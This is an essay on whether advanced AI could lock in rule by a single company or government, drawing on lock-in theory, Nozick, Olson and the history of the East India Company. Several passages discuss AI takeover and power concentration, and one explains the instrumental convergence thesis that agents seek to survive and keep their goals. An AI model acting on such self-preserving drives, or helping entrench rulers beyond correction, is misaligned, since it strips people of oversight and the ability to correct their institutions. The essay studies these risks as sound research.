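# Whether advanced AI would entrench one ruling organisation, and how institutions can stay correctable

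## The question and the terms it needs

Political theorists, historians and writers on the long-term future have studied what happens when one organisation gains enough power to rule. Some hold that its origin matters little. They argue that a company that came to govern would have to raise revenue, keep armed force, settle disputes and watch for rivals, and would become much like a state as a result. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) add that advanced technology could make such rule permanent. Together, the two claims amount to a prediction that any organisation that comes to rule will do so in much the same way, whoever founded it, and that nobody will be able to undo its rule.

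Suppose that a company gains that kind of power in one version of the coming century, and that a national government gains it in another. The company's founders meant to enrich their shareholders, and the government's founders meant to make their nation secure. In a thousand years this difference might no longer matter, for either of two reasons. The rulers might grow alike, until both worlds had the same taxes, police and purposes. Or both might fall, as empires have so far, and later events might erase their influence. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this second possibility, that the effects of present actions "wash out" over time, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues against it. He also allows for either kind of ruler, writing that the dominant military power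 he imagines after the arrival of advanced AI "could be a country or a company".

His argument, like much of the literature, relies on a few terms from AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, as defined in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it slightly less strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Cost matters politically because a ruler can replace human soldiers and clerks only if the machines are affordable as well as capable. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could soon become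 a decisive advantage during such a period.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend, whether or not those aims are good, so a perfectly aligned system could faithfully serve a tyrant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in its glossary that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

### A single authority at the top

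The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

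A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept it and can check on one another, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread until it coordinates the whole world without a government in the usual sense. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people and groups who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. A world government would fall short of being a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Every ruling company or state in history has fallen much further short, since each had rivals.

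The claim that all singletons would rule alike is therefore partly true by definition, because anything without the power to suppress threats and control taxation would not be a singleton. The definition does not specify how a singleton would use those powers, and Bostrom warns against assuming it would have the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a tendency to expand. Some singletons might, but a superintelligent machine might instead enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so lightly that people hardly noticed it from day to day. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, but the concept does not depend on that forecast.

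### Three accounts of lock-in

A hypothetical dictator commands an army of loyal machines. She could dissolve her government with a single order at any time, but neither she nor any successor she picks ever does. Three accounts of the term "lock-in" differ on whether her society has become locked in.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures might contain no humans (extinction), no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Finnveden and colleagues quote a definition from the same book, under which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This definition fits a world whose inhabitants all hate it but cannot coordinate to leave it. It is harder to apply to a dictatorship, because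 the dictator can easily make changes that her subjects cannot, and someone must first decide whose options count. Finnveden and colleagues decline to use the definition for that reason, and note that the decision is even harder with beings whose creators made them averse to certain changes. MacAskill similarly objects that definitions based on the impossibility of escape leave out rulers who could change society but won't, whom he considers among the central cases.

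Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of probability rather than ability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run state was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial chance. Suppose that before a war, ten forms of world government each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing in the long run, and that after it two of them share 95 per cent of the probability. The war was a lock-in event, although nobody yet knows which of the two will prevail. By probability they mean roughly the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random.

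Under this definition, the dictator's regime is locked in if such an observer would bet heavily on its survival, even though she is free to end it. Extinction also counts as lock-in. So does the departure of many independent groups to colonise space in different directions, if no authority could ever again coordinate them. Lock-in therefore does not require a ruler. The same writers use a narrower term, global value lock-in, for the case that worries them most. It means that all powerful actors come to hold values from a much reduced range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will later adopt values from outside it.

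As Finnveden and colleagues admit, this account does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess about the good society from the settled views of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument. Both are very likely to stay as they are. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether rule by one organisation can be undone, because the thoughtful society could still correct itself if it found a mistake.

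MacAskill calls theirs the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he focuses on a broader notion, persistent path dependence. An effect has this property if history could easily have gone another way, if the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future. No particular regime has to survive. In his example, the United States and China compete to become the global hegemon after the creation of aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country won might still make the long-run future better or worse in expectation. The thousand-year question is almost exactly the same, with the company and the government in place of the two countries.

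People who disagree about what makes a future good will disagree about which events qualify under this definition. It also excludes permanent differences that make the world neither better nor worse, and anything that would have happened anyway. If every possible winner would build the same permanent tyranny, the company's victory over the government has no path-dependent effect, even though billions of people live under a rule they cannot escape. Ord's wording, unlike MacAskill's, covers that case. The probabilistic sense of lock-in is the most useful for comparing institutions, as long as one also asks who could still change course.

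None of the three accounts gives a date. MacAskill sees no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of path dependence, and describes how a regime might gradually become locked in. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it implies that the point of no return could come well before anyone had the means to rule indefinitely. He guesses, without offering a calculation, that the variance in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

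### The same means or the same ends

The idea that ruling organisations grow alike contains two claims that need separate evidence. Convergence of control is the claim that rulers with different origins end up with the same means of rule, such as force, taxation, courts and surveillance. Convergence of aims is the claim that they end up wanting the same things. The two are easy to confuse because observers see the means. An observer who sees a company and a government both collecting taxes and reading the mail learns little about what either is trying to achieve.

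*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses about artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will still pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Such intermediate goals include staying in existence, keeping their present goals, improving their own reasoning, and acquiring better technology and more resources. For example, all of these would help an agent that cared only about counting grains of sand.

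The argument applies to companies and states only by analogy, because an organisation is not a single mind. The analogy still has some force. Revenue, armed force and knowledge of one's enemies are useful to a trading company, a theocracy and a welfare state alike, so one would expect to find them in all three. The list also includes protecting present goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it still holds them later. A ruling organisation that followed this logic would use its police and schools to keep its founding purposes intact, and the more control it had, the longer those purposes would last. Different organisations would then seek similar kinds of control and use them to preserve their different aims. The reasoning is weakest where an organisation depends on human staff, because, as Bostrom observes, people often seem happy to let their final values drift, and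 the organisation may drift with them.

Moral insight might bring the aims together. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and act on it. If they would, even a global dictatorship might have a good chance of turning out well, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. They could cite the wide agreement that already exists on the value of health, wealth and autonomy.

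MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such goods are useful for nearly every purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence about people's final values. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers might not close the gap, because rulers could choose advisers who share their worldview, as politicians do today. Great wealth does not reliably make people pursue the general good either. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or some 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse rightly treat this as weak evidence, since the rulers of a far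 richer world might behave differently.

Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions with real philosophical ambition might all converge on very similar behaviour from very different starting points, for example if some form of moral realism is true (the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion). Aims could also converge on something bad. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more prone than others to sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. If such people are more likely to rise to the top of both firms and governments, a firm and a government might come to share a purpose without either having any moral insight.

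If both convergences hold, it matters little who wins, and the question is whether anyone should be allowed to win. If only control converges, the winner's aims may last as long as its rule, and the choice between the company and the government could be among the most consequential in history.

### What makes an institution correctable

Whichever organisation gains power, much depends on whether people can still correct mistakes. An institution is correctable if people can change its rulers, rules and aims through a working procedure, without a war or the institution's collapse. Three tests of this are who can remove the rulers, who can change the rules, and who can find out that something is wrong.

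An ordinary public company or democracy has answers to all three. Shareholders can vote out directors, and citizens can vote out a government. Both have procedures for amending their founding documents. Auditors, courts and newspapers uncover things that the people in charge would rather hide. Any one of these can fail while the others work. Without a free press, voters may never learn that they have a reason to change their government. If people have a free press but no vote, they may know exactly what is wrong and have no remedy short of revolt. And if they can replace their rulers but not the rules, a bad constitution stays in force no matter who governs.

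A procedure for correction can also exist but have no effect. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse their leader, because somebody would have designed them to. Most new beings would be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and parents or governments might be able to choose human children's preferences too. Such a regime could hold honest elections every year and never lose one. Its whole population would resemble the dictator who could change course but never does. The regime would fail the test of discovery, even if it passed the other two tests on paper, because nobody in it would be disposed to notice that anything was wrong.

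Each test is harder for a singleton. Bostrom observes that when a single state goes wrong, the rest of the world limits the damage. Competitors overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology filters in, and the example of more flourishing societies inspires reform. A bad singleton would face none of these outside checks, so any correction would have to come from within. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain diverse societies within itself to reduce the danger.

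An institution can be correctable and still be powerful and long-lasting. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. These means of correction need protection too, since elections can't correct anything if any general can suspend the election law. Some of the techniques that could lock in a particular creed might also protect the means of correction. Getting this right would matter most for a world government. With no competing states, and with AI to help enforce it, its constitution could last for an extremely long time. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the design of new global institutions enormously important.

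## Would a private protection firm turn into a state?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people with no government who buy protection from private firms. He argued that one of those firms would become a state without anyone intending it. If he was right, control can converge on one organisation even if nobody sets out to rule.

Nozick wanted to show how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* recounts that he took up the project after meeting the economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist who held that every state violates people's rights. Because Nozick's purpose was moral, his argument includes both predictions about what people would do and claims about what they would be entitled or obliged to do. Only the predictions bear on how a powerful firm would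 behave.

### From quarrelling neighbours to a minimal state

Nozick starts from John Locke's "state of nature", in which people have rights to life, liberty and property but no common authority to enforce them. Everyone may defend these rights and punish those who violate them. But the weak cannot enforce their rights, and people favour themselves when they judge their own disputes and punish too harshly. Feuds drag on because neither side can be sure that the other has finished retaliating.

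In Nozick's account, people form associations whose members defend one another. Being always on call is tiresome, and a group that answers every call can be drawn into disputes by its most quarrelsome members. Nozick predicts that associations will adopt procedures for deciding who is in the right, and that specialists will start to sell protection.

Sooner or later, two private protection firms will back opposite sides in a dispute. If one firm always wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, clients move closer to their firm or switch to the nearer one, and a border forms. If the two are evenly matched, they may agree to obey a common court to avoid further fighting, and Nozick then counts them as parts of a single federal system. In all three cases, nearly everyone in a territory ends up under one system of judgement and enforcement.

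Most markets do not end this way. Nozick argues that protection does because its value is relative. A car is useful even if better ones exist, but a protection firm loses whenever it fights a stronger one. Its clients then leave, which weakens it further.

The dominant protective association, as Nozick calls the winner, does not yet look like a state, because some people outside it still enforce their own rights and because it protects only its customers. It announces to these outsiders that it will punish anyone who uses an unreliable or unfair procedure against its clients. The argument up to this point is only prediction. Nozick predicts this step too, but he also argues that the association is morally entitled to take it, since everybody has a right to resist such procedures. The association claims no special right, but it has a monopoly in practice because only it is strong enough to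 act on its own judgement against everyone else. Nozick calls the result an ultraminimal state, which controls the use of force but protects only those who pay.

The ban leaves the outsiders unable to deter clients who wrong them. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must make up for the disadvantage they impose. If they stop an epileptic from driving, for instance, they owe him enough to get around by taxi, minus what a car would have cost him. The cheapest way to compensate the outsiders is to protect them against the association's own clients, at a reduced fee for those who cannot afford the full one. Everyone then has some protection, and the association has become a minimal state, which guards people against force, theft and fraud and does little else.

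This last step depends almost entirely on moral duty. Nozick concedes that the people running an ultraminimal state might refuse to pay the compensation, and that he has assumed people generally do what they ought. A firm without scruples could stop a step earlier, holding a monopoly of force and accepting no duties to anyone but its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick never replied to his many critics. The earlier step, from many firms to one, matters most for convergence of control.

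### Could rival firms stay rivals?

The economist David Friedman, in *The Machinery of Freedom* (second edition, 1989), expects that there would still be many protection firms. He defends anarcho-capitalism, a system in which private businesses supply police, courts and even law. In his example, a man comes home to find his television missing. His protection agency, Tannahelp, has a camera in the living room that recorded Joe Bock taking it. Tannahelp asks Bock to return the television and pay ten dollars for the agency's trouble, or six employees will come to collect it in the morning. Bock answers that he has a protection agency too, called Dawn Defense.

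A battle would cost both agencies far more than a television. They would have to pay their staff extra for the danger and raise their prices, and they would lose customers to cheaper competitors. So they go to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds Bock guilty, Dawn Defense stands aside, and if not, Tannahelp pays Bock and his agency an indemnity.

Friedman thinks that once such agencies were common, each pair would agree on a court in advance, so that no murderer could hold out for a lenient judge after the crime. They could also bargain over the law itself. Suppose one agency's customers would pay $20,000 a year for a court that allows the death penalty, and another's would pay $40,000 a year for a court that forbids it. The second agency could pay the first $30,000 a year to accept a court that forbids it, and both would gain. Agencies that liked fighting would lose business, because their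 customers could switch to another agency without moving.

Nozick could call this his third outcome, a federation under agreed courts. Friedman would reply that no single system need exist, since in principle every pair of agencies could use a different court and a different body of law. He does expect many agencies to share courts for convenience, and much of the later argument depends on how widely they would share them.

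Protection agencies would hold much of the society's weaponry, and they might combine to form a government. Friedman takes this danger more seriously than war between agencies. He admits that in the last resort only an armed population could stop them, but he gives two reasons to think such a takeover unlikely. First, the agencies' managers would have risen by pleasing customers, whereas politicians and generals rise partly because they want power and use it well. Second, there would be too many agencies to conspire. He guesses that the number in the United States would be "nearer 10,000 than 3", because the performance of existing police forces suggests that an agency with a million clients would be far too large to be efficient.

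In *Law as a Public Good*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1992) replied that Friedman's agencies have to be good at cooperating to settle disputes but bad at cooperating to divide up the market. Unlike a supermarket, which can serve its shoppers during a price war with its rivals, a protection agency cannot protect its clients if the other agencies ignore its decisions. A new agency therefore needs recognition from those already in business.

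In his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen adds that the agencies' network must be able to punish outlaws who defy its arbitrators. It could use the same punishments on a peaceful firm that merely undercut an agreed price. The members could then divide up territory and begin to tax. Cowen thinks the number of independent courts of last resort matters, not the number of agencies, since today's many separate police forces still act together. If collusion succeeded only among neighbouring agencies, the result would be many small governments instead of one large one. He also doubts that business people are less dangerous than officials, and suggests that a private network might be better at staging a coup because its owners could keep the profits.

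In his *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993), Bryan Caplan, also an economist and more sympathetic to the anarchists, considered Cowen's argument a real advance on earlier warnings about collusion, which critics had seldom tried to justify. He objected that agencies might need only to deal with one another in pairs, without any network. A decade later, Caplan and Stringham's *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003) argued that Cowen had failed to distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Arbitration is self-enforcing because once the other agencies arbitrate, each does best to arbitrate too, much as a driver does best to keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses. A cartel is less stable, since each member gains by quietly undercutting the others. Firms that cooperate on arbitration may therefore still fail to sustain a cartel. Caplan and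 Stringham drew their evidence from case studies of how networks behaved before and after antitrust law.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept the distinction but think the gap is smaller than Caplan and Stringham suppose. When two agencies confront each other, each most wants the other to back down. Either one backing down would keep the peace, even if the victim's agency gives way to the thief's. To get rulings based on evidence, the agencies must agree on who belongs to the network, who may judge, which rules apply and how to expel a member that disobeys.

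A group organised enough to do that can also refuse to arbitrate with a new firm, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. Young Guns must then fight or surrender in every dispute, and it will lose customers either way. A member of an ordinary cartel gains business by breaking the agreement, but a member of this group that gives in to Young Guns may lose clients to tougher agencies and risks expulsion. Cowen and Sutter grant that fixing prices would be harder than keeping newcomers out.

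They offer two historical parallels. Merchants formed guilds to organise boycotts of cities whose princes seized traders' goods, and the guilds often went on to shut out new merchants. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs much of American college sport, began in the early 1900s by writing rules to make football less violent. In 1952 it approved penalties for colleges that paid their players, and it limited athletes' compensation to tuition, room and board while the major programmes earned millions. These cases are good evidence that a body formed to keep order can turn to restricting competition, but much weaker evidence that it would go on to tax people by force, since neither the guilds nor the NCAA did so and both operated under existing governments.

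The economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposes a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*. He agrees with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers without much coordinated effort, and with Caplan that networks might matter little, but he shares Cowen's worry about collusion, so he would put private law under antitrust regulation. However, a regulator able to break up a cartel of armed firms would itself be the strongest force in the territory.

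The exchange makes Nozick's single dominant association plausible, though far from inevitable. It seems most likely if the agencies come to depend on one court of last resort, and least likely if any two can settle their disputes between themselves. Cowen and Sutter also note that governments exist all over the world, which suggests that open competition in the use of force seldom lasts, though it doesn't show that those governments began as firms.

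### The bandit who settles down

Conquest is a more familiar way for a state to begin. The economist Mancur Olson argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that voluntary agreement can keep the peace in a band of 50 or 100 people, because each family enjoys a good share of the order it helps to maintain. In a society of a million, a person who works to keep order gets about a millionth of the benefit and bears the whole burden of that work, so hardly anyone does it. Olson knew of no large society that had obtained order by contract, and he thought that bandits had supplied it instead.

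He based his model on China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and kept much of the proceeds, yet most people there seem to have preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, since the next gang will take anything he leaves, and his victims stop producing much. A stationary bandit monopolises theft in one place, so he gains by leaving his victims enough to keep producing what he will take next year.

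A hypothetical example shows how this limits how much the bandit takes. Suppose a territory would produce $240 million a year untaxed, and that output falls steadily as the tax rate rises, reaching zero at 100 per cent, because people will not work for income they cannot keep. Suppose also that the alternative to the bandit is a ruling majority whose members together earn a third of market income and share the tax revenue among themselves. The figures are in millions of dollars and leave out the cost of governing.

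| Tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Majority's revenue plus its after-tax earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0 | 80 |
| 25% | 180 | 45 | 90 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 80 |
| 75% | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who lives on taxes will choose a tax rate of 50 per cent, because any higher rate shrinks the economy so much that he collects less. The majority does best at 25 per cent. At that rate it collects $15 million less than the ruler would, but its members keep $25 million more of their own earnings. The majority prefers the lower rate because a fall in output reduces its members' wages as well as its tax revenue, while the ruler loses only tax revenue.

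McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of market income, it redistributes nothing, and in this territory half would be enough.

The ruler also has a reason to spend on public goods. At a tax rate of 50 per cent he receives half of any increase in output, so he will build a $1 million road that adds $3 million to output, because it brings him $1.5 million. He will not build a $1 million road that adds $1.5 million, because he would get back only $750,000, although the territory as a whole would gain. Olson's general rule is that a ruler keeps spending on public goods until his last dollar raises national income by the reciprocal of his share, which here is two dollars. For the same reason he stops others from robbing or killing his taxpayers.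 McGuire (2001) writes that even the most rapacious dictator will invest in his economy if his government is going to last, and cites Suharto's Indonesia as an example.

Democracies do not always do better. Olson notes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no financial reason to stop seeking favours for its members until those favours cost society at least a hundred times what the members gain.

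The stationary bandit's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill worth $10 million pays $1 million a year in tax, and ignore interest. If he expects to rule for thirty years, he can collect $30 million by leaving the mill alone. If he expects to fall within a year, he can get $1 million by taxing it or up to $10 million by seizing it. He then also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. Olson says that such a ruler has become a roving bandit again.

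An autocrat can promise never to seize property, but nobody can hold him to it, because if a judge could overrule him, he would no longer be an autocrat. Owners know this and invest less, even when the ruler is sincere. Succession is uncertain for a similar reason, since any body able to install the next ruler could also remove the present one. Olson thinks this partly explains why subjects accepted hereditary monarchy and had good reason to sincerely wish the king a long life.

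The harder an autocrat is to remove, the more reason he has to look after his territory, which is a problem for anyone who wants rulers to be easy to remove. Olson's answer is secure democracy, where courts and rights outlast any particular government. He doubts that people will win it merely because they would be better off. Each rebel risks everything for a tiny share of the benefit, and those who do overthrow an autocrat usually take his place. In his account, democracy arises without outside help when no leader can defeat the others and the rival groups are too mixed together geographically to divide the country, as in England at the Glorious Revolution of 1689. If he is right, correctable government begins when force is dispersed, but the mechanisms that Nozick and Cowen describe would concentrate it.

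### What the ruler wants

Nozick's firm sells protection and Olson's bandit steals, but both end up with a near-monopoly on armed force, and both have reason to settle disputes and keep other predators away. This is a good argument that the two would end up with similar control, provided that rival protectors can't coexist for long. In Olson's case, the ruler must also expect to stay and must live off what his subjects produce. A ruler with another source of income, such as mines or foreign subsidies, would have less reason to keep his subjects safe or prosperous.

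The case for convergence of aims is much weaker. Olson assumes that every ruler is rational and self-interested, which he calls a caricature and adopted partly to treat autocrats and democrats alike. Even under this assumption, self-interest determines only how much a ruler extracts, not how the ruler spends it. Rulers have spent the surplus on the pyramids, Versailles and the Taj Mahal, and Olson believes that autocrats' appetites for military power, prestige and territory have cost their subjects more than any palace. A company in the same position could pay the surplus out as dividends.

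Some rulers may not be trying to maximise revenue. Cowen raised this doubt in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), citing Stalin and Mao. Olson partly answered the Stalin example by arguing that Stalin's regime found a way to take a larger share of output for its own purposes than any before it. That fits a ruler who wants the largest possible surplus, but it does not explain what he wanted the surplus for. A ruler who cares more about remaking society than about revenue may accept the ruin of his economy, and the limits in Olson's model would not restrain him.

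Nozick's account has the same gap, where the association becomes a minimal state only if the people in charge accept a duty to outsiders. Nozick, Cowen and Olson also treat the ruling organisation largely as a single actor and leave aside who controls it from within. A firm that taxed and fought wars, as the East India Company did, might keep serving its shareholders or come to pursue other aims. These models cannot be used to predict which, because they assume the ruler's aims rather than explain them.

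## The East India Company, a firm that governed

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, a charter to trade with Asia. By the 1850s the Company ruled well over 100 million people in India, kept nearly 300,000 soldiers, and had not traded for two decades. It is one of the closest historical parallels to Nozick's protection firm. The British Parliament took most of a century to bring the Company under control.

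### From trade to taxation

The Company had a monopoly of British trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The historian Philip Stern argues, according to a review in the journal *Connections*, that from its origins it was also a political body with sovereign powers. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, explain that European rulers gave such powers to private investors because early modern states were too weak to project much force across oceans themselves. A company with its own ships and soldiers could protect its trade more cheaply than merchants who relied on others to do so, and its permanent capital helped it survive failed voyages.

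For most of its first 150 years, the Company had little chance to conquer anything in India, where the Mughal Emperor ruled over 100 million people. It kept a few coastal settlements, shipped silver out, and brought textiles and tea home. According to Bowen's *The Business of Empire*, its stockholders collected their dividends and took little interest in the twenty-four directors they elected each year.

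The Mughal Empire broke up during the eighteenth century, and in the 1740s Britain's war with France spread to India. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, nominally the Emperor's governor, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company defeated him at Plassey the next year and won again in 1764. In 1765 the Emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Contemporaries expected this right to bring in £2 million to £4 million a year, and the Company used the money to enlarge its army.

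*Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2020) compiles the Company's later revenues from its own budgets, and *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) collects estimates of the size of its forces. Together with Bowen's figures, they give a rough picture of the Company's growth.

| | Start of territorial rule | Early 1830s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ruled | 30 million (1765) | 93.7 million (1833) | 145 million (1859) |
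| Yearly revenue | £2–4 million (1765, expected) | £18.1 million (1832–33) | £31.7 million (1857–58) |
| Troops | 3,000 (at Plassey, 1757) | 130,000 (1832) | 289,529 (1851) |

The figures come from different kinds of records and are not strictly comparable. Bowen cites a calculation that puts taxes for 1833 at £22.7 million, well above the total in the budgets.

The Company's owners wanted trade, and its directors had not asked for an empire. In 1767 the Company's secretary told the House of Commons, "We don't want conquest and power", and the directors opposed new conquests for decades afterwards. But their letters took months to reach India, where governors-general such as Richard Wellesley gained territory as they fought to make the Company supreme over the local states.

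At first the Company could tax Bengal but not fully govern it, because the nawab's officials still ran much of the civil administration. *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State* (Roy, 2023) describes how little the Company's officers knew about what tax the land could yield. They suspected the zamindars, the rural magnates who collected the tax, of hiding their wealth. They sent out investigators, some of whom turned out to be corrupt, and auctioned the right to collect revenue, usually to wealthy outsiders.

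In 1793, under the Permanent Settlement, the Company fixed Bengal's land revenue for ever, at a level higher than most zamindars could afford. In return, the zamindars received title deeds that they could sell, mortgage or leave to their heirs, and that courts independent of the executive would enforce. Roy is puzzled that they accepted without protest, and suggests that they were too varied a group to resist together and valued the legal protection. In a later paper, *Constructing a colonial state*, Roy argues that the settlement strengthened the flow of revenue and so helped to pay for a centrally controlled army. The Company had given up future tax increases in exchange for a dependable income, much as Olson's stationary bandit might.

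The Company also sold protection to states such as Awadh, a rich state to the west of Bengal. Roy estimates that Awadh's payments for its defence came to about 74 per cent of its revenue between 1786 and 1792. Payments on that scale left client states unable to raise their own armies, and treaties limited their military options. By the nineteenth century Awadh had no other protector to turn to, unlike Friedman's customers, who could switch to another agency if theirs became too expensive. The Company annexed Awadh in 1856.

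The states that the Company fought had similar spending priorities. In the 1790s the Company's three main territories spent about 81 per cent of their revenue on the military, and the Peshwa, the leading Maratha ruler, had spent about 80 per cent around 1780. Roy disagrees with some historians' conclusion that the Company was simply another Indian successor state. He argues that the Company and its rivals faced the same pressure to arm but paid for it differently. The rivals granted land and tax rights to their commanders, who then became harder to control. The Company kept tax and army under one treasury, which allowed it to sustain its military spending, and its revenue grew while theirs shrank.

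### Correction from London

Drought and crop failure brought famine to Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Estimates of the death toll range from 1 million to 10 million. The Company tried to stop merchants from hoarding and exporting grain, and spent a little on imports. Its share price crashed in 1769, and it soon needed help from the British government.

Reports of corruption and misrule had circulated in Britain for years, but Parliament got its opportunity to intervene when the Company ran short of money. The Regulating Act of 1773 placed a governor-general and council at Calcutta over the Company's territories and provided for a Supreme Court there. A companion Act limited dividends and directed profits towards paying off debt. Parliament passed these Acts eight years after the grant of the diwani and about three years after the famine. The council was soon divided, and wars against Mysore and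 the Marathas strained the Company's finances further.

The 1773 Act had also left ministers without a permanent body to supervise the Company. Pitt's India Act created one in 1784, a board of commissioners usually known as the Board of Control, with authority over the government and revenues of British India. The Company had to submit yearly accounts of its trade, taxes and debts. Its directors remained in office, but on political matters they now answered to the government of the day.

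The next reforms had more to do with trade than with misrule. The Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, which gave its critics a regular chance to demand changes. Private British merchants wanted a share of the trade, and Adam Smith's ideas had made monopolies unpopular. Parliament allowed some private trade in 1793, then ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813, almost half a century after the diwani, and its monopoly of trade with China in 1833.

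Parliament also tried to find out which of the Company's debts came from trade and which from government. The Charter Act of 1813 required separate accounts for the two, but the Company and the Board of Control then bargained over where to enter particular items, and Nogues-Marco finds that the nature of the debts remained obscure. Even an overseer with full legal access to the books could not tell exactly how the debt divided between the Company's shareholders and its subjects.

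In 1833 Parliament required the Company to give up trading and govern its territories in trust for the Crown. All the Company's debts became debts of India, and Indian taxes funded a guaranteed dividend for its shareholders, ahead of other charges.

The last and most serious failure came in 1857, when Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied and the revolt spread across much of northern India. One rough estimate is that 800,000 Indians died in the fighting and in the famines and epidemics that followed. In 1858, ninety-three years after the diwani, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown. It again protected the dividends, and the Company survived as a legal shell. Parliament later provided for redeeming the Company's stock, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874.

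These reforms depended on Parliament's power over the Company. Parliament could refuse to renew the charter and could grant or withhold financial relief, and the directors and their headquarters were in London. The Company was also legally subject to the Mughal Emperor, in whose name it collected the revenues of Bengal, but he had no army capable of enforcing his wishes, so the Company did much as it liked. Legal authority over a firm achieves little without the power to enforce it, and the same would be true for a government confronting an AI company.

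Parliament's advantage also grew. Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states prospered only while their home governments were weak and their military costs were low. By the late eighteenth century, neither condition held. Wars of conquest cost the companies more than they earned, and European governments were learning to administer distant territory themselves. The Dutch East India Company's governor in Batavia had more subjects than the Netherlands had people, but the company was bankrupt by 1800, and the Dutch state later ruled its territories directly. Phillips and Sharman call what happened to the English company "creeping nationalization".

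The people the Company governed had almost no part in any of this. They had no votes in Parliament, and the reforms mostly served British interests. The charters of 1793 and 1813 set the order in which the Company should spend its Indian revenue after collection costs: the army and navy, interest on debt, salaries, goods for shipment to Britain, and repayment of debt. Public works averaged about 3 per cent of spending between 1788 and 1858. Nogues-Marco calculates that unskilled labourers spent nearly their whole wage on coarse grain in the early nineteenth century, whereas a subsistence diet had taken 47 per cent of their wage in 1595.

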